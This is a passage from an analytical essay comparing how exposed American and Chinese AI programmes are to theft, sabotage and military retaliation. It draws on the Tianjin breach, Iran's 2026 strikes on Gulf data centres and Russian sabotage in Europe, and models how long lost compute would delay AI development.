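The Chinese case most relevant to AI is the alleged breach of a state-run supercomputing centre in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. In February 2026 someone began advertising more than 10 petabytes of data supposedly taken from it. Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that CNN couldn't verify the theft, but that several experts who saw samples thought they were genuine. Some of the documents bore the Chinese marking for "secret".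 The person claiming responsibility said the copying had taken about six months.

If that is true, about 55 terabytes left the centre on an average day. At that rate, copying out a model with two terabytes of weights would have taken less than an hour. Nobody at the centre seems to have noticed for half a year. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, saw nothing especially clever in the method. An intruder with that much time inside could plausibly have done damage too, although access to stored files doesn't always give control of the machines.

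Cary told CNN that Chinese cybersecurity had been poor for a very long time across many industries and organisations, and that China's own policymakers describe it as still improving. A 2025 government white paper listed stronger protection for networks, data and AI as a priority.

### Chinese AI labs

The leading Chinese labs are mostly private companies, so the Chinese state's record of protecting its own programmes is only indirect evidence of how secure the labs are. Little is publicly known about the labs' own security, and what is known reflects poorly on them.

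In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained users' chat histories and secret keys, and a visitor could have taken full control of it, which makes the case relevant to sabotage as well as theft. However, the database belonged to DeepSeek's public services, and nothing suggests that it gave access to a training run. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. One mistake at a young company that had suddenly become famous is weak evidence of how good its defences are almost two years later.

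Dean has a more general reason for rating Chinese labs below American ones in 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek publishes its model weights and mostly followed methods that others had pioneered, so it had few secrets worth paying to protect. A lab in that position has little reason to worry about theft, but it should worry about sabotage as much as any other lab, since publishing the last model doesn't protect the training run for the next one. If it has skipped defences because it doesn't fear theft, it will also be more exposed to sabotage.

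There is no good public evidence of a hardened Chinese AI site like the fictional one at Tianwan. Huawei's site at Horinger is visible from space, and the national data centre hubs spread compute out instead of gathering it in one zone. Beijing may have smaller secret facilities, and it would have good reason to put military AI in them.

### One project or several

The Chinese zone in *AI 2027* is safer from hackers partly because it gathers so much of the country's AI development in one place. Some people want Western governments to centralise in the same way, by merging the leading labs into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at every kind of task. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether such a merger would make AI more secure.

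There are two arguments that merging five companies' AI projects into one would improve security. The first is that a merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer advanced models to guard. The second is that it would have more money than any one of the companies and could probably draw on the government's best security.

However, a single merged project would be a more valuable target, so rivals would put more effort into attacking it, and they might attack earlier, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects, so a large enough merged project could have more of them than the separate companies did. A merger may also be unnecessary, because the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them.

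Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal but that China would make more effort to steal them, and they don't know which effect would be larger. They expect merging projects to help more against weaker thieves, who would fail. They tentatively think centralisation would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, warns that a government project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

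This argument is mostly about theft, and it changes when the threat is sabotage. Someone who steals the best model from one of five similar labs gets nearly as much as someone who steals from a country's only lab, but a saboteur who disables one of the five leaves four running.

For example, if five labs hold equal shares of a country's AI capacity and an attacker tries to disable each one with a 20 per cent chance of success, the country loses 20 per cent of its capacity on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of losing all five labs is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If the labs instead merge on one site, where much better security cuts the chance of a successful attack to 10 per cent, the average loss falls to 10 per cent, but the chance of losing everything rises to 1 in 10. If the attacker then puts all its effort into that site and raises its chance of success back to 20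 per cent, the average loss returns to 20 per cent and the chance of losing everything rises to 1 in 5.

A merged project could avoid much of this by spreading its work over several sites, but it would then have more links and more staff to guard. Five separate labs are less independent than the example assumes, because they share suppliers and may run the same faulty software. Still, the example shows why a sealed zone might appeal more to a government that fears spies than to one that fears missiles. In *AI 2027*, more than half of China's compute is at Tianwan by August 2027, and the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres, which an air gap could not prevent.

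Centralising could also bring on the kind of attack it was meant to withstand. Hadshar and Davidson mention that a single American project might provoke China into trying to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

### Breaches that closed states hide

Any comparison of these cases has to allow for breaches that never became public. If the United States and China each had 20 serious breaches, and half the American ones and a tenth of the Chinese ones came to light, the public would know of ten American breaches and two Chinese ones. American security would look five times worse even though it was the same. Nobody outside China knows what share of Chinese breaches becomes public.

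The Chinese government's response to the Shanghai leak gives some idea of how low the share might be. Censors quickly removed discussion of it from the Chinese internet, and weeks later the authorities still hadn't acknowledged it, Hmaidi and Arcesati wrote at the time. American officials aren't always frank either. The House Oversight Committee found that OPM had misled the public about the extent of the damage and made false statements to Congress, but Congress was able to investigate and publish its findings.

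The leaks from Shanghai, i-Soon and Tianjin all became public because someone wanted to sell the data or embarrass its owner. A foreign intelligence service that broke into a Chinese lab to prepare for sabotage would do neither. Cary suspects that some governments interested in the Tianjin data already have it. So the break-ins that matter most for retaliation are probably the least likely to be publicly listed.

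This bias depends more on secrecy than on nationality. The public learned of the fourth spy at Los Alamos only in 2019, more than 70 years after the war, in one of the world's most open countries. A classified American AI project could hide its failures too. If Washington took over the labs, the number of reported breaches would probably fall even if security did not improve.

The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because histories of espionage are full of successful operations, while attacks that guards and air gaps defeated usually stay secret or leave nothing to report. The successful cases show that determined attackers can get into protected state programmes, but not how often such attackers fail, which is what the third premise is about.

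Hiding security flaws also makes them last longer. The Shanghai data may have been exposed for 14 months before the media noticed, according to RFA's *Shanghai data breach exposes suppression of 'white-hat' security research in China*. Where independent researchers risk punishment for reporting flaws, the first person to reveal an open database may be someone selling its contents.

At Natanz, outsiders could check the government's claims. Iran's nuclear chief said that vigilance had stopped the virus before it did any harm, and the president admitted to trouble with a limited number of centrifuges. But International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors published quarterly counts of the machines, which implied much more serious damage. No inspectors count the working chips in Chinese data centres. American intelligence agencies may know much more about Chinese defences than the public does, but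 they would have good reason to keep secret any weakness they hoped to use.

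## What retaliating states have chosen to hit

Air strikes are much harder to hide than network break-ins, so a war leaves a fuller record of what governments attack and what they leave alone. The most relevant war for AI began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded with what Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls the first deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centres. Most of the data centres Iran hit or threatened belonged to private American companies. One explanation is that private data centres are soft targets, but there are several others.

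### The attacks in order

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who owned the target | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged one in Bahrain | American company | Amazon confirmed it |
| 11 March | A missile hit a Bank Sepah building in Tehran | Iranian state | Iran confirmed a strike; accounts of the building differ |
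| 11 March | An Iranian news agency listed 29 technology targets | American companies | Published threat |
| 31 March | Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies | Mostly American companies | Published threat |
| 1–2 April | Iran hit a Bahraini telecoms building with Amazon systems inside, and claimed a hit on Oracle in Dubai | Bahraini telecoms company; American company | Press reports for Bahrain; only Iran's word for Dubai |
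| 3 April | A Guards general threatened the Stargate UAE data centre | Emirati and American companies | Published threat |
| 6 April | An air strike hit Sharif University's computing centre in Tehran | Public university | The university confirmed it |
| 21 July | The Guards claimed a cruise missile attack on Amazon in Bahrain | American company | Amazon didn't comment |
| 15 September | Amazon said it couldn't restore some of the data in the UAE | American company | Amazon's statement |
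| October and November | Iranian officials threatened data centres across the Gulf | American companies and Gulf states | Published threats |

Reports disagree about the first attack. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that another came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to the statement reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) counts all three as struck. Iran's Fars News Agency later said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site, but it isn't clear that it had. The Intercept (2026) dates the attack to three days after the war began, but it happened one day after. The error probably comes from the date of Amazon's first statement blaming drones, which it made early on 3 March, Gulf time. Amazon had previously mentioned only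 "objects" that caused sparks and fire.

After the explosions, fires broke out, the buildings lost power, and water from the firefighting ruined more equipment. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region stopped working.

Accounts of the Bank Sepah strike describe the target differently. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a data centre with salary records for the army and the Revolutionary Guards, the parallel force that carried out most of the attacks on Amazon. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reports that the bank was processing military pay when the missile destroyed the building. CGTN's *Iran says it will target US-Israeli economic, banking interests in region* (2026) calls it an administrative building. Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic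 and tech targets* quotes Iran's foreign minister, who described a bank branch "full of employees". All four descriptions could fit one building, but the choice of words affects whether the strike looks lawful.

The motive is also uncertain. Goldman, in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, writes that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's attacks, presumably meaning this one. If that is right, the strike is the only clear case of retaliation in kind in the war. But Georgia Tech says only that American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile, and disrupting the pay of Iran's soldiers would have been enough reason to strike.

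Later that day Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guards, published its list of 29 targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. CSIS counts six sites belonging to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Some of the sites were offices rather than data centres. Iran's military command separately promised to hit American and Israeli banks and economic interests in the region.

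On 31 March the Guards went further and named 18 companies, which they accused of helping to track Iranians for assassination. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) gives the full list and the terms. The Guards said that from the evening of 1 April they would hit one company facility for every assassination in Iran, and they told employees to leave their workplaces. Iran hit Amazon even though it isn't on that list, though some later reports say it was.

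The Financial Times reported that this strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's leading telecoms company, which manages Amazon systems there (cited in Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026). The Guards claimed on 2 April to have hit Oracle in Dubai as well. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) quotes them as saying they were "disabling the terror machine".

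Four days later, an air strike destroyed the computing centre at Sharif University of Technology, Iran's best-known engineering school. The university's president wrote that the attack wiped out servers and decades of research data. The centre also supported Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

A ceasefire followed within days, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation the next day. The site had already been offline for months. Goldman, writing two weeks later, treats the attack as fact and mentions satellite images of extensive damage, though some of that damage could date from the spring. Goldman also dates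 the first Bahrain attack to 30 April, but that was the date of Amazon's last public update.

Goldman counts at least five data centres that the two sides attacked. Five is a safe minimum, covering Amazon's three sites, Bank Sepah and Sharif. The total rises to seven if the Batelco building was separate from the Amazon site damaged in March and the Oracle claim is true.

Amazon gave its fullest account of the losses on 15 September. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the Bahrain operation was still offline. Amazon runs three groups of data centres in the UAE, and it had given up on recovering anything that customers had stored only in one of them. Most customers had moved elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

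Threats have continued since then. In October Iran threatened to attack data centres, AI sites, undersea cables and oil facilities in seven Gulf countries if the United States and Israel resumed their attacks, according to Ведомости's *Иран пригрозил ударами по дата-центрам в Персидском заливе* (2026). On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's security chief, told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (quoted in Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026).

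In between, Iran had a chance to act on these threats and apparently didn't. American jets struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island in mid-November, and Iran responded by attacking air defences and launch sites at a base in Kuwait and a radar at a base in Bahrain, according to Al-Monitor's *Gulf nations attacked after US strikes Iranian island* (2026). Both host countries said they had repelled the attacks. These were well-defended military targets, so Iran evidently doesn't always choose the softest target within reach.

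### Why Iran might have chosen them

Iran gave a different reason for each threat or attack. In March the Guards threatened to hit company facilities in return for assassinations. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) describes how a Guards general threatened Stargate UAE in April if the United States bombed Iran's power and desalination plants. In July the Guards presented the attack on Amazon as revenge for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Nobody had sabotaged an Iranian AI project in any of these cases. Iran was using data centres for cross-domain retaliation, as valuable targets it could hit in response to almost any provocation.

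Range helps to explain why Iran hit the Gulf. Bahrain and the main cities of the UAE are within about 250 kilometres of the Iranian coast. Janes, a publisher of military intelligence, lists two of Iran's ballistic missiles with maximum ranges of 700 and 900 kilometres, and Iran has no known missile that could reach the American mainland. But range doesn't explain which targets Iran chose within the Gulf, because thousands of hotels, factories and office blocks there are just as close.

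Unlike most of these targets, data centres are both valuable and hard to protect. Their fences and cameras are meant to stop people on the ground. Georgia Tech suggests that Iran may have treated data centres as targets of opportunity because they are large, fairly fragile and lack air defences of their own.

This is the war's best evidence that softness attracts attacks. However, the places Iran hit are a misleading guide to what it was trying to hit. By 23 March the UAE said it had engaged 1,789 drones, 352 ballistic missiles and 15 cruise missiles. Only a tiny share of what Iran launched struck data centres, and nobody outside Iran knows where most of the rest was going.

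Damage counts can misrepresent what Iran aimed at if some targets are better defended than others. Suppose Iran sends 100 drones at military bases and 100 at commercial buildings, and the defenders stop 98 of the first group and 90 of the second. Two drones then hit bases and ten hit commercial buildings, so anyone counting the damage would think Iran preferred commercial targets by five to one. Air defences were in fact good enough for this to matter. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, reported on 11 March that the UAE had failed to intercept 21 Iranian ballistic missiles, of which 19 fell in the sea.

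Iran's published lists avoid this problem, since air defences don't affect which names appear on them. The lists suggest that Iran chose companies more for their nationality than for their softness. Of the 18 companies that the Guards named in March, 16 are famous American ones, including Boeing, Tesla, General Electric and JP Morgan, whose buildings have little in common with data centres. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

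Neither of Iran's lists includes a Chinese company, although an Alibaba data centre in Dubai is presumably about as soft a target as an Amazon one. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a smaller but growing presence in the region, and that hitting any foreign company's data centre would arguably frighten investors just as much. Iran's heavy dependence on trade with China is probably enough to explain why Chinese companies are not on the lists.

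Iran says it targets the companies because they work for the American military. Fars said of the March attack that Amazon supported American military intelligence, and the Guards gave the same explanation for the July attack. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Several news organisations also reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, running on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence and target identification in the strikes on Iran.

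The companies do military work, but they may not have done it at the sites Iran hit. American rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on Pentagon bases unless they have special permission, and legal researchers cited by Georgia Tech knew of no such permission for the Gulf. The Intercept also found it unclear whether the damaged sites were used for any military work. If Iran mainly wanted to disrupt the Pentagon's computing, it probably chose the wrong targets.

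International law gives Iran a reason to emphasise military use, whatever its actual motive. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, explained to The Intercept that a data centre is a lawful target only if that particular site is making a real contribution to military operations at the time. An attacker who admitted to hitting a bank's cloud provider to scare investors would be admitting to a war crime. Statements about military contracts are therefore weak evidence of the Guards' motives, even where the contracts exist.

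The remaining explanation is pressure on the Gulf governments. They have spent heavily to become an AI hub and to look like a calm place to invest, and they have pledged more than $2 trillion in AI-related investments with the United States. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thinks Rezaei's latest threat was addressed to Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as well as Washington, to make the Gulf governments talk the Americans out of another attack (reported in 文, 2026, *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*). Goldman adds that insurance for data centres is becoming much more expensive and that some insurers no longer want to cover certain risks.

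This explanation fits the widest range of Iran's behaviour. Iran also attacked refineries, airports and hotels, which have no Pentagon cloud contracts, and in October it threatened cables and oil facilities as well as AI sites. Stargate UAE fits too, as a showpiece of the partnership between the UAE and the United States. Krieg's account is incomplete, because pressure on hosts doesn't explain why Iran's lists spared Chinese companies. Most likely Iran wanted to hurt the United States and its Gulf partners together, and of the targets that would hurt both, it had the most success with the badly defended ones.

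### State-owned targets in the same war

None of these reasons depends on private ownership. Showing that ownership mattered would require state-owned targets that Iran could have reached just as easily but left alone, and there were few in this war. On 5 March, two Iranian missiles hit a refinery in Bahrain, where the state owns the refining industry. The UAE's airports also belong to local governments.

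G42, the state-linked AI company in Abu Dhabi, was on the Guards' list of 18 companies with Apple and Microsoft. bne IntelliNews takes this as a sign that Iran considers the UAE complicit in sharing intelligence with its enemies. G42's close links to a government evidently did not lead Iran to spare it, and may have been why Iran threatened it.

Inside Iran, the data centres known to have been hit belonged to a state bank and a public university. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, cites civil society reports of at least two strikes on data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Guards. Hearst wrote in Middle East Eye that some 30 universities were attacked during the war and that the damaged buildings at Sharif included an AI centre. Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure inside academic institutions. Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University,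 Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) reported that a Sharif professor had told the Associated Press the university was "a purely academic institution".

The United States and Israel had started the war, so these strikes are better evidence of exposure than of how states retaliate. They still count against the view that state-run AI is the harder target. Sharif's computing centre was in a closed country and had a national army to protect it, but it fared about as badly as Amazon's sites in Bahrain. State ownership gave little protection once the attacker could fly over the capital. However, a campus isn't a hardened facility, and Iran may have kept more important computers somewhere safer.

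### What the Gulf attacks cannot show about American sites

Some of the sites that best fit Iran's stated reasoning for retaliation are in the United States. The Intercept reports that Microsoft runs cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon from Des Moines and northern Virginia, and that Oracle has Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. It also discusses Amazon's data centre in Indiana, one of the largest frontier AI sites in the world, which was used in building Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, thought that such a site could become a lawful target if it was currently training a model for use in military operations, for example to improve object recognition.

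We can infer almost nothing about how soft these places are from the fact that Iran didn't hit them with missiles, because Iran couldn't reach them from the air. It might also have feared a far heavier American response, or decided that the Gulf sites were good enough targets. Rezaei takes this last view in public. According to 央视网's *伊朗威胁要打美AI数据中心* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, he said that Iran wouldn't need to attack the American mainland to bring down the core of the American economy.

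That boast is hard to believe. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) notes that Rezaei offered no evidence, and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have around half of the world data centre market by 2030. Iran could seriously harm the Gulf's AI ambitions without touching most American compute.

American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing Iran when it hit Amazon, and the American raids came every night in July, so Iran had less to fear from counter-retaliation than a country at peace would. A Chinese government considering its first strike on an American data centre would have much more to lose. The damaged sites were also regional cloud centres, and there is no sign that a frontier lab trained its models in any of them.

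### Earlier attacks attributed to Iran

Iran has attacked companies in the United States before, through their networks. Between late 2011 and mid-2013, hackers flooded the websites of American banks with so much traffic that customers couldn't log in. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians who worked for companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Prosecutors said the attacks hit 46 victims, mostly financial companies, on at least 176 days and cost them tens of millions of dollars. The hackers didn't take money or destroy records.

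A 2013 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden describes the bank attacks as retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet had damaged a guarded state plant at Natanz, and Iran apparently responded by attacking private companies whose websites had to be open to the public. An American enrichment plant or weapons laboratory would have been a closer match for Natanz but a much harder target. This is the strongest historical example for the common claim that private labs are softer targets.

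Even so, the banks were an obvious symbolic target and not just a soft one, because American sanctions were cutting Iran off from the international financial system at the time. A government that wants to attack American finance will mostly hit private companies, because the United States has hardly any state-owned banks. If nine out of ten attractive targets in a country are private, an attacker who ignores ownership will still hit private ones nine times out of ten.

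In August 2012, malicious software called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-owned oil company, and left an image of a burning American flag. American officials blamed Iran, whose own state oil industry had suffered a similar attack that April. In that sense it was close to retaliation in kind, though Saudi Arabia wasn't the main suspect in the earlier attack. State ownership hadn't kept the intruders out of Aramco's office network, but oil kept flowing because the production systems were separate.

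Aramco suffered far more in September 2019, when drones and cruise missiles hit two of its oil facilities and briefly cut Saudi production by about half. The United States blamed Iran, which denied it. The attack got through even though Saudi Arabia had expensive American air defences and the facilities were among the most important state-owned sites in the world.

The owner's identity mattered most in the attack on Las Vegas Sands. In October 2013 Sheldon Adelson, the casino company's chief executive and largest shareholder, publicly suggested that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. The following February hackers wiped much of the company's computer network. Press reports put the cost at $40 million or more. Clapper, the intelligence director at the time, later attributed the attack to Iran. Iran attacked Adelson's company even though many other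 Las Vegas casinos had comparable networks. The 2014 hack of Sony, which the United States blamed on North Korea, similarly followed a film that had offended the country's leader.

Weak security mattered in the Sands case after the company had been chosen as a target. The hackers reportedly struggled with the main network and got in through a smaller casino that the company owned in Pennsylvania. A government could likewise decide to punish a particular frontier lab and then look for its least protected office or supplier. Having better security than other labs would then help less than it does against criminals, who can move on to an easier victim.

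### Russian sabotage in Europe

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is the closest recent parallel to a ground attack on a data centre, because it uses people inside the target country instead of missiles or hacking. It responds mainly to European support for Ukraine, combining retaliation with an effort to stop supplies from arriving there. Russia denies responsibility.

Seth Jones's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (2025) records three Russian attacks in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The Associated Press, using a broader definition, documented 145 incidents between the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and December 2025. In Jones's data, just over half of the targets were in transport or government and about a fifth were industrial, a category that includes arms companies, so private arms makers are prominent targets but a minority of the total.

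Arms makers supplying Ukraine have faced some of Russia's most serious plots. In 2024 American and German intelligence agencies reportedly foiled a Russian plan to kill Armin Papperger, the chief executive of Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms manufacturer, which was supplying Ukraine with shells. That year a fire also gutted a Berlin factory owned by Diehl, whose defence business makes air defence missiles that Ukraine uses. Western security officials suspected Russian sabotage, but no court has established it. Papperger had become a hard target, with police protection comparable to a senior politician's, and was presumably targeted because of the shells.

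One of the worst attacks came much earlier, in 2014, when explosions at an ammunition depot in Vrbětice, in the Czech Republic, killed two people. The Czech government later blamed Russian military intelligence. The state owned the depot and a private arms trader rented space there, so it is hard to say whether the saboteurs hit a private company or a government site, and they probably didn't care. The same would be true of an attack on a private lab's computers in a data centre on government land.

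More recent operations have often relied on amateurs whom Russian handlers recruit online for small payments. In March 2024 a group of young men in London burned a warehouse that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine, and a British court later jailed their leader, Dylan Earl, for 17 years. Such recruits can't get into a guarded base, so they tend to hit soft targets, but the handlers chose this warehouse because of what it was sending to Ukraine. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a railway line in Poland that carries supplies towards the Ukrainian border, and the Polish government blamed people working for Russia. The railway is state-owned, but hundreds of kilometres of track are impossible to guard.

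According to Georgia Tech, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data centre linked to the Russian military in 2024. This shows that a state-linked site in a closed society can also be a practical target for retaliation.

The United States has seen much less of this campaign than Europe, though it may have come close to an attack. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at cargo depots in Germany, Poland and Britain. Polish prosecutors believe the saboteurs were also testing a route for parcels to the United States and Canada. The White House reportedly warned Moscow in private, and no similar device is known to have ignited on a flight to America. The warning may have deterred Russia, or the investigation in Europe may have broken up the network first.

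## How far a successful attack would set each side back

The side with the easier targets doesn't necessarily lose more when someone attacks them. Suppose one country spreads its compute equally over ten sites, and any attempt to disable a site has a 60 per cent chance of success. A second country has three equal sites with better protection, so an attempt works only 30 per cent of the time. The expected loss from one attempt is:

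- Ten sites: 0.6 × 1/10 = 6 per cent of the country's compute
- Three sites: 0.3 × 1/3 = 10 per cent of the country's compute

The first country is twice as easy to hit but loses a little over half as much. Whether it keeps that advantage depends on how long the attack goes on:

| Attack | Ten softer sites | Three harder sites |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% lost | 10% lost |
| Three attempts on different sites | 18% lost | 30% lost |
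| One attempt on every site | 60% lost | 30% lost |
| Repeated attempts until every site is down | 17 attempts on average | 10 attempts on average |

The softer country does worse only in the third case, where the attacker tries every site once and then has to stop, perhaps because the defenders have worked out the method. A government retaliating for one act of sabotage would more likely hit one site or a few, as in the first two rows.

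### How concentrated each side's compute is

The real countries differ in total compute as well as in number of sites. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. China would therefore have to destroy about 86 per cent of American compute to reduce it to China's level.

By a rough calculation, Colossus 2, the largest site, has about 5 per cent of American compute, and the five largest sites together have about 16 per cent. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce another 23 million in 2026. If 72 per cent of the combined total is in the United States, the country has about 31 million. The sites' true shares may be somewhat higher, since some of the newest chips are not yet installed. Even without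 all five sites, the United States would have about six times as much compute as China.

The Institute for Progress's forecast implies that China will have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents within its borders by the end of the year. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 2 per cent of that total. On these figures, the United States would lose more from one successful attack on a big site, which supports the common claim. But China may have larger sites that outsiders haven't found. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats published figures for Chinese AI supercomputers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China reveals little.

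Some of China's compute is abroad. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the largest uncertainty about rented compute comes from one cluster in Johor, Malaysia, associated with ByteDance and the American company Oracle. Sabotaging a cluster like that would hurt a Chinese lab, but it would also do damage in a third country, possibly to an American company's property.

### A model of strikes on AI compute

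In 2026 a researcher posted a quantitative model of such losses to LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. The model estimates how long physical attacks on compute would delay a country trying to build superintelligence. Delaney, whose probabilities for MAIM appeared earlier, mentored the project.

The model has four parts. The first is the amount of "effective compute" a developer needs to reach a given level of AI. Effective compute combines hardware with better methods, so if a new method halves the computing needed for the same result, effective compute doubles. The second part is a forecast of each country's hardware, based on Dean's projection of world growth. The author expects China's share of world compute to fall from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, as the United States partly closes off legal imports, smuggling and foreign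 rentals. The third part estimates how fast methods improve as compute grows. In the fourth, the author removes some of the hardware and calculates how much later the country reaches the given level of AI.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | Sites with 50 to 90 per cent of installed compute | Very little lasting delay |
| Minimal, chip supply | The most advanced chip and packaging factories | Peak delay nearly ten times longer, but much less effective late in development |
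| Medium | Both, once | Similar peak delay, which declines more slowly |
| Maximal | Both, then 90 per cent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

In these scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. The author's overall estimate for physical sabotage is a delay of one to five years. Attacking early works better because there are fewer sites and most of the chips don't exist yet, but that is when a government has the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous enough to justify an attack.

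The author expects that even the minimal attack on data centres would have to hit several dozen targets, some of which would require separate strikes on different buildings or grid connections. That estimate may be too low, because all the sites in Epoch AI's database together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute.

The growth forecast and the estimate of improving methods both come from people at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. They expect AI to speed up AI research dramatically, so that better methods soon make up for missing chips. If this feedback is weaker than they expect, a country would depend on its hardware for longer, and the delays could be longer than the model predicts. But a cruder estimate gives delays of a similar length. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute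 with a lead of one to two years, so permanently losing 90 per cent of its compute should set a country back by about that long.

### How quickly new chips make up for lost ones

Losing installed compute has little lasting effect because the industry is growing so fast. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In a recent database update, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 1.11 million to 1.48 million H100-equivalents, an increase more than four times the size of Horinger.

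Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to triple its stock every year. An attack destroys 90 units. If construction continues on schedule, its stock after *t* years is

100 × 3ᵗ − 90

The country is back to 100 units after seven months. The table shows how far behind its original plan it would be, measured by how much earlier the plan would have reached the same level. It also shows the delay if the attack frightens investors into building only half as much.

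| Time after attack | Planned stock | Stock if building continues | Behind by | Stock if building halves | Behind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 25 months | 10 | 25 months |
| 1 year | 300 | 210 | 4 months | 110 | 11 months |
| 2 years | 900 | 810 | 1 month | 410 | 9 months |

After two years, the lost investment matters much more than the lost chips. The strike model assumes that the government would pay to keep construction going, even though an attack would probably discourage private investors and insurers. That would be expensive, since annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, or about 3 per cent of American GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

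Private ownership may do the most harm when a lab has to recover from an attack. Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the five largest American hyperscalers would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies in that position need lenders and shareholders to keep supplying money, and the attacks in the Gulf have already made data centre insurance more expensive. A government that owns its AI programme could order the builders to continue. But most leading Chinese labs are also private, and they too would have to reassure investors unless Beijing stepped in.

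### Giving the surviving compute to one lab

A country can also recover by using its remaining chips differently. In one version of the model, the government gives the leading lab 90 per cent of the surviving compute and of any compute built afterwards, and the lab uses all of it for AI research and development.

To see why this helps so much, suppose the country has 100 units of compute and its leading lab uses 20. The lab spends half its share on research and half on serving customers, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, so research gets 10 units. An attack then destroys 90 of the country's 100 units.

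- If the lab loses the same proportion as everyone else, it has 2 units left, and research gets 1.
- If the government gives the lab 90 per cent of what survives, research gets 9.

The lab's research compute falls by a tenth instead of nine-tenths. If the attack had destroyed only 80 units, research would have ended up with 18, more than before. The author finds that a weak attack on chip supply can also increase a lab's research compute, for example if a Chinese blockade of Taiwan alarms Washington into concentrating American compute in one lab.

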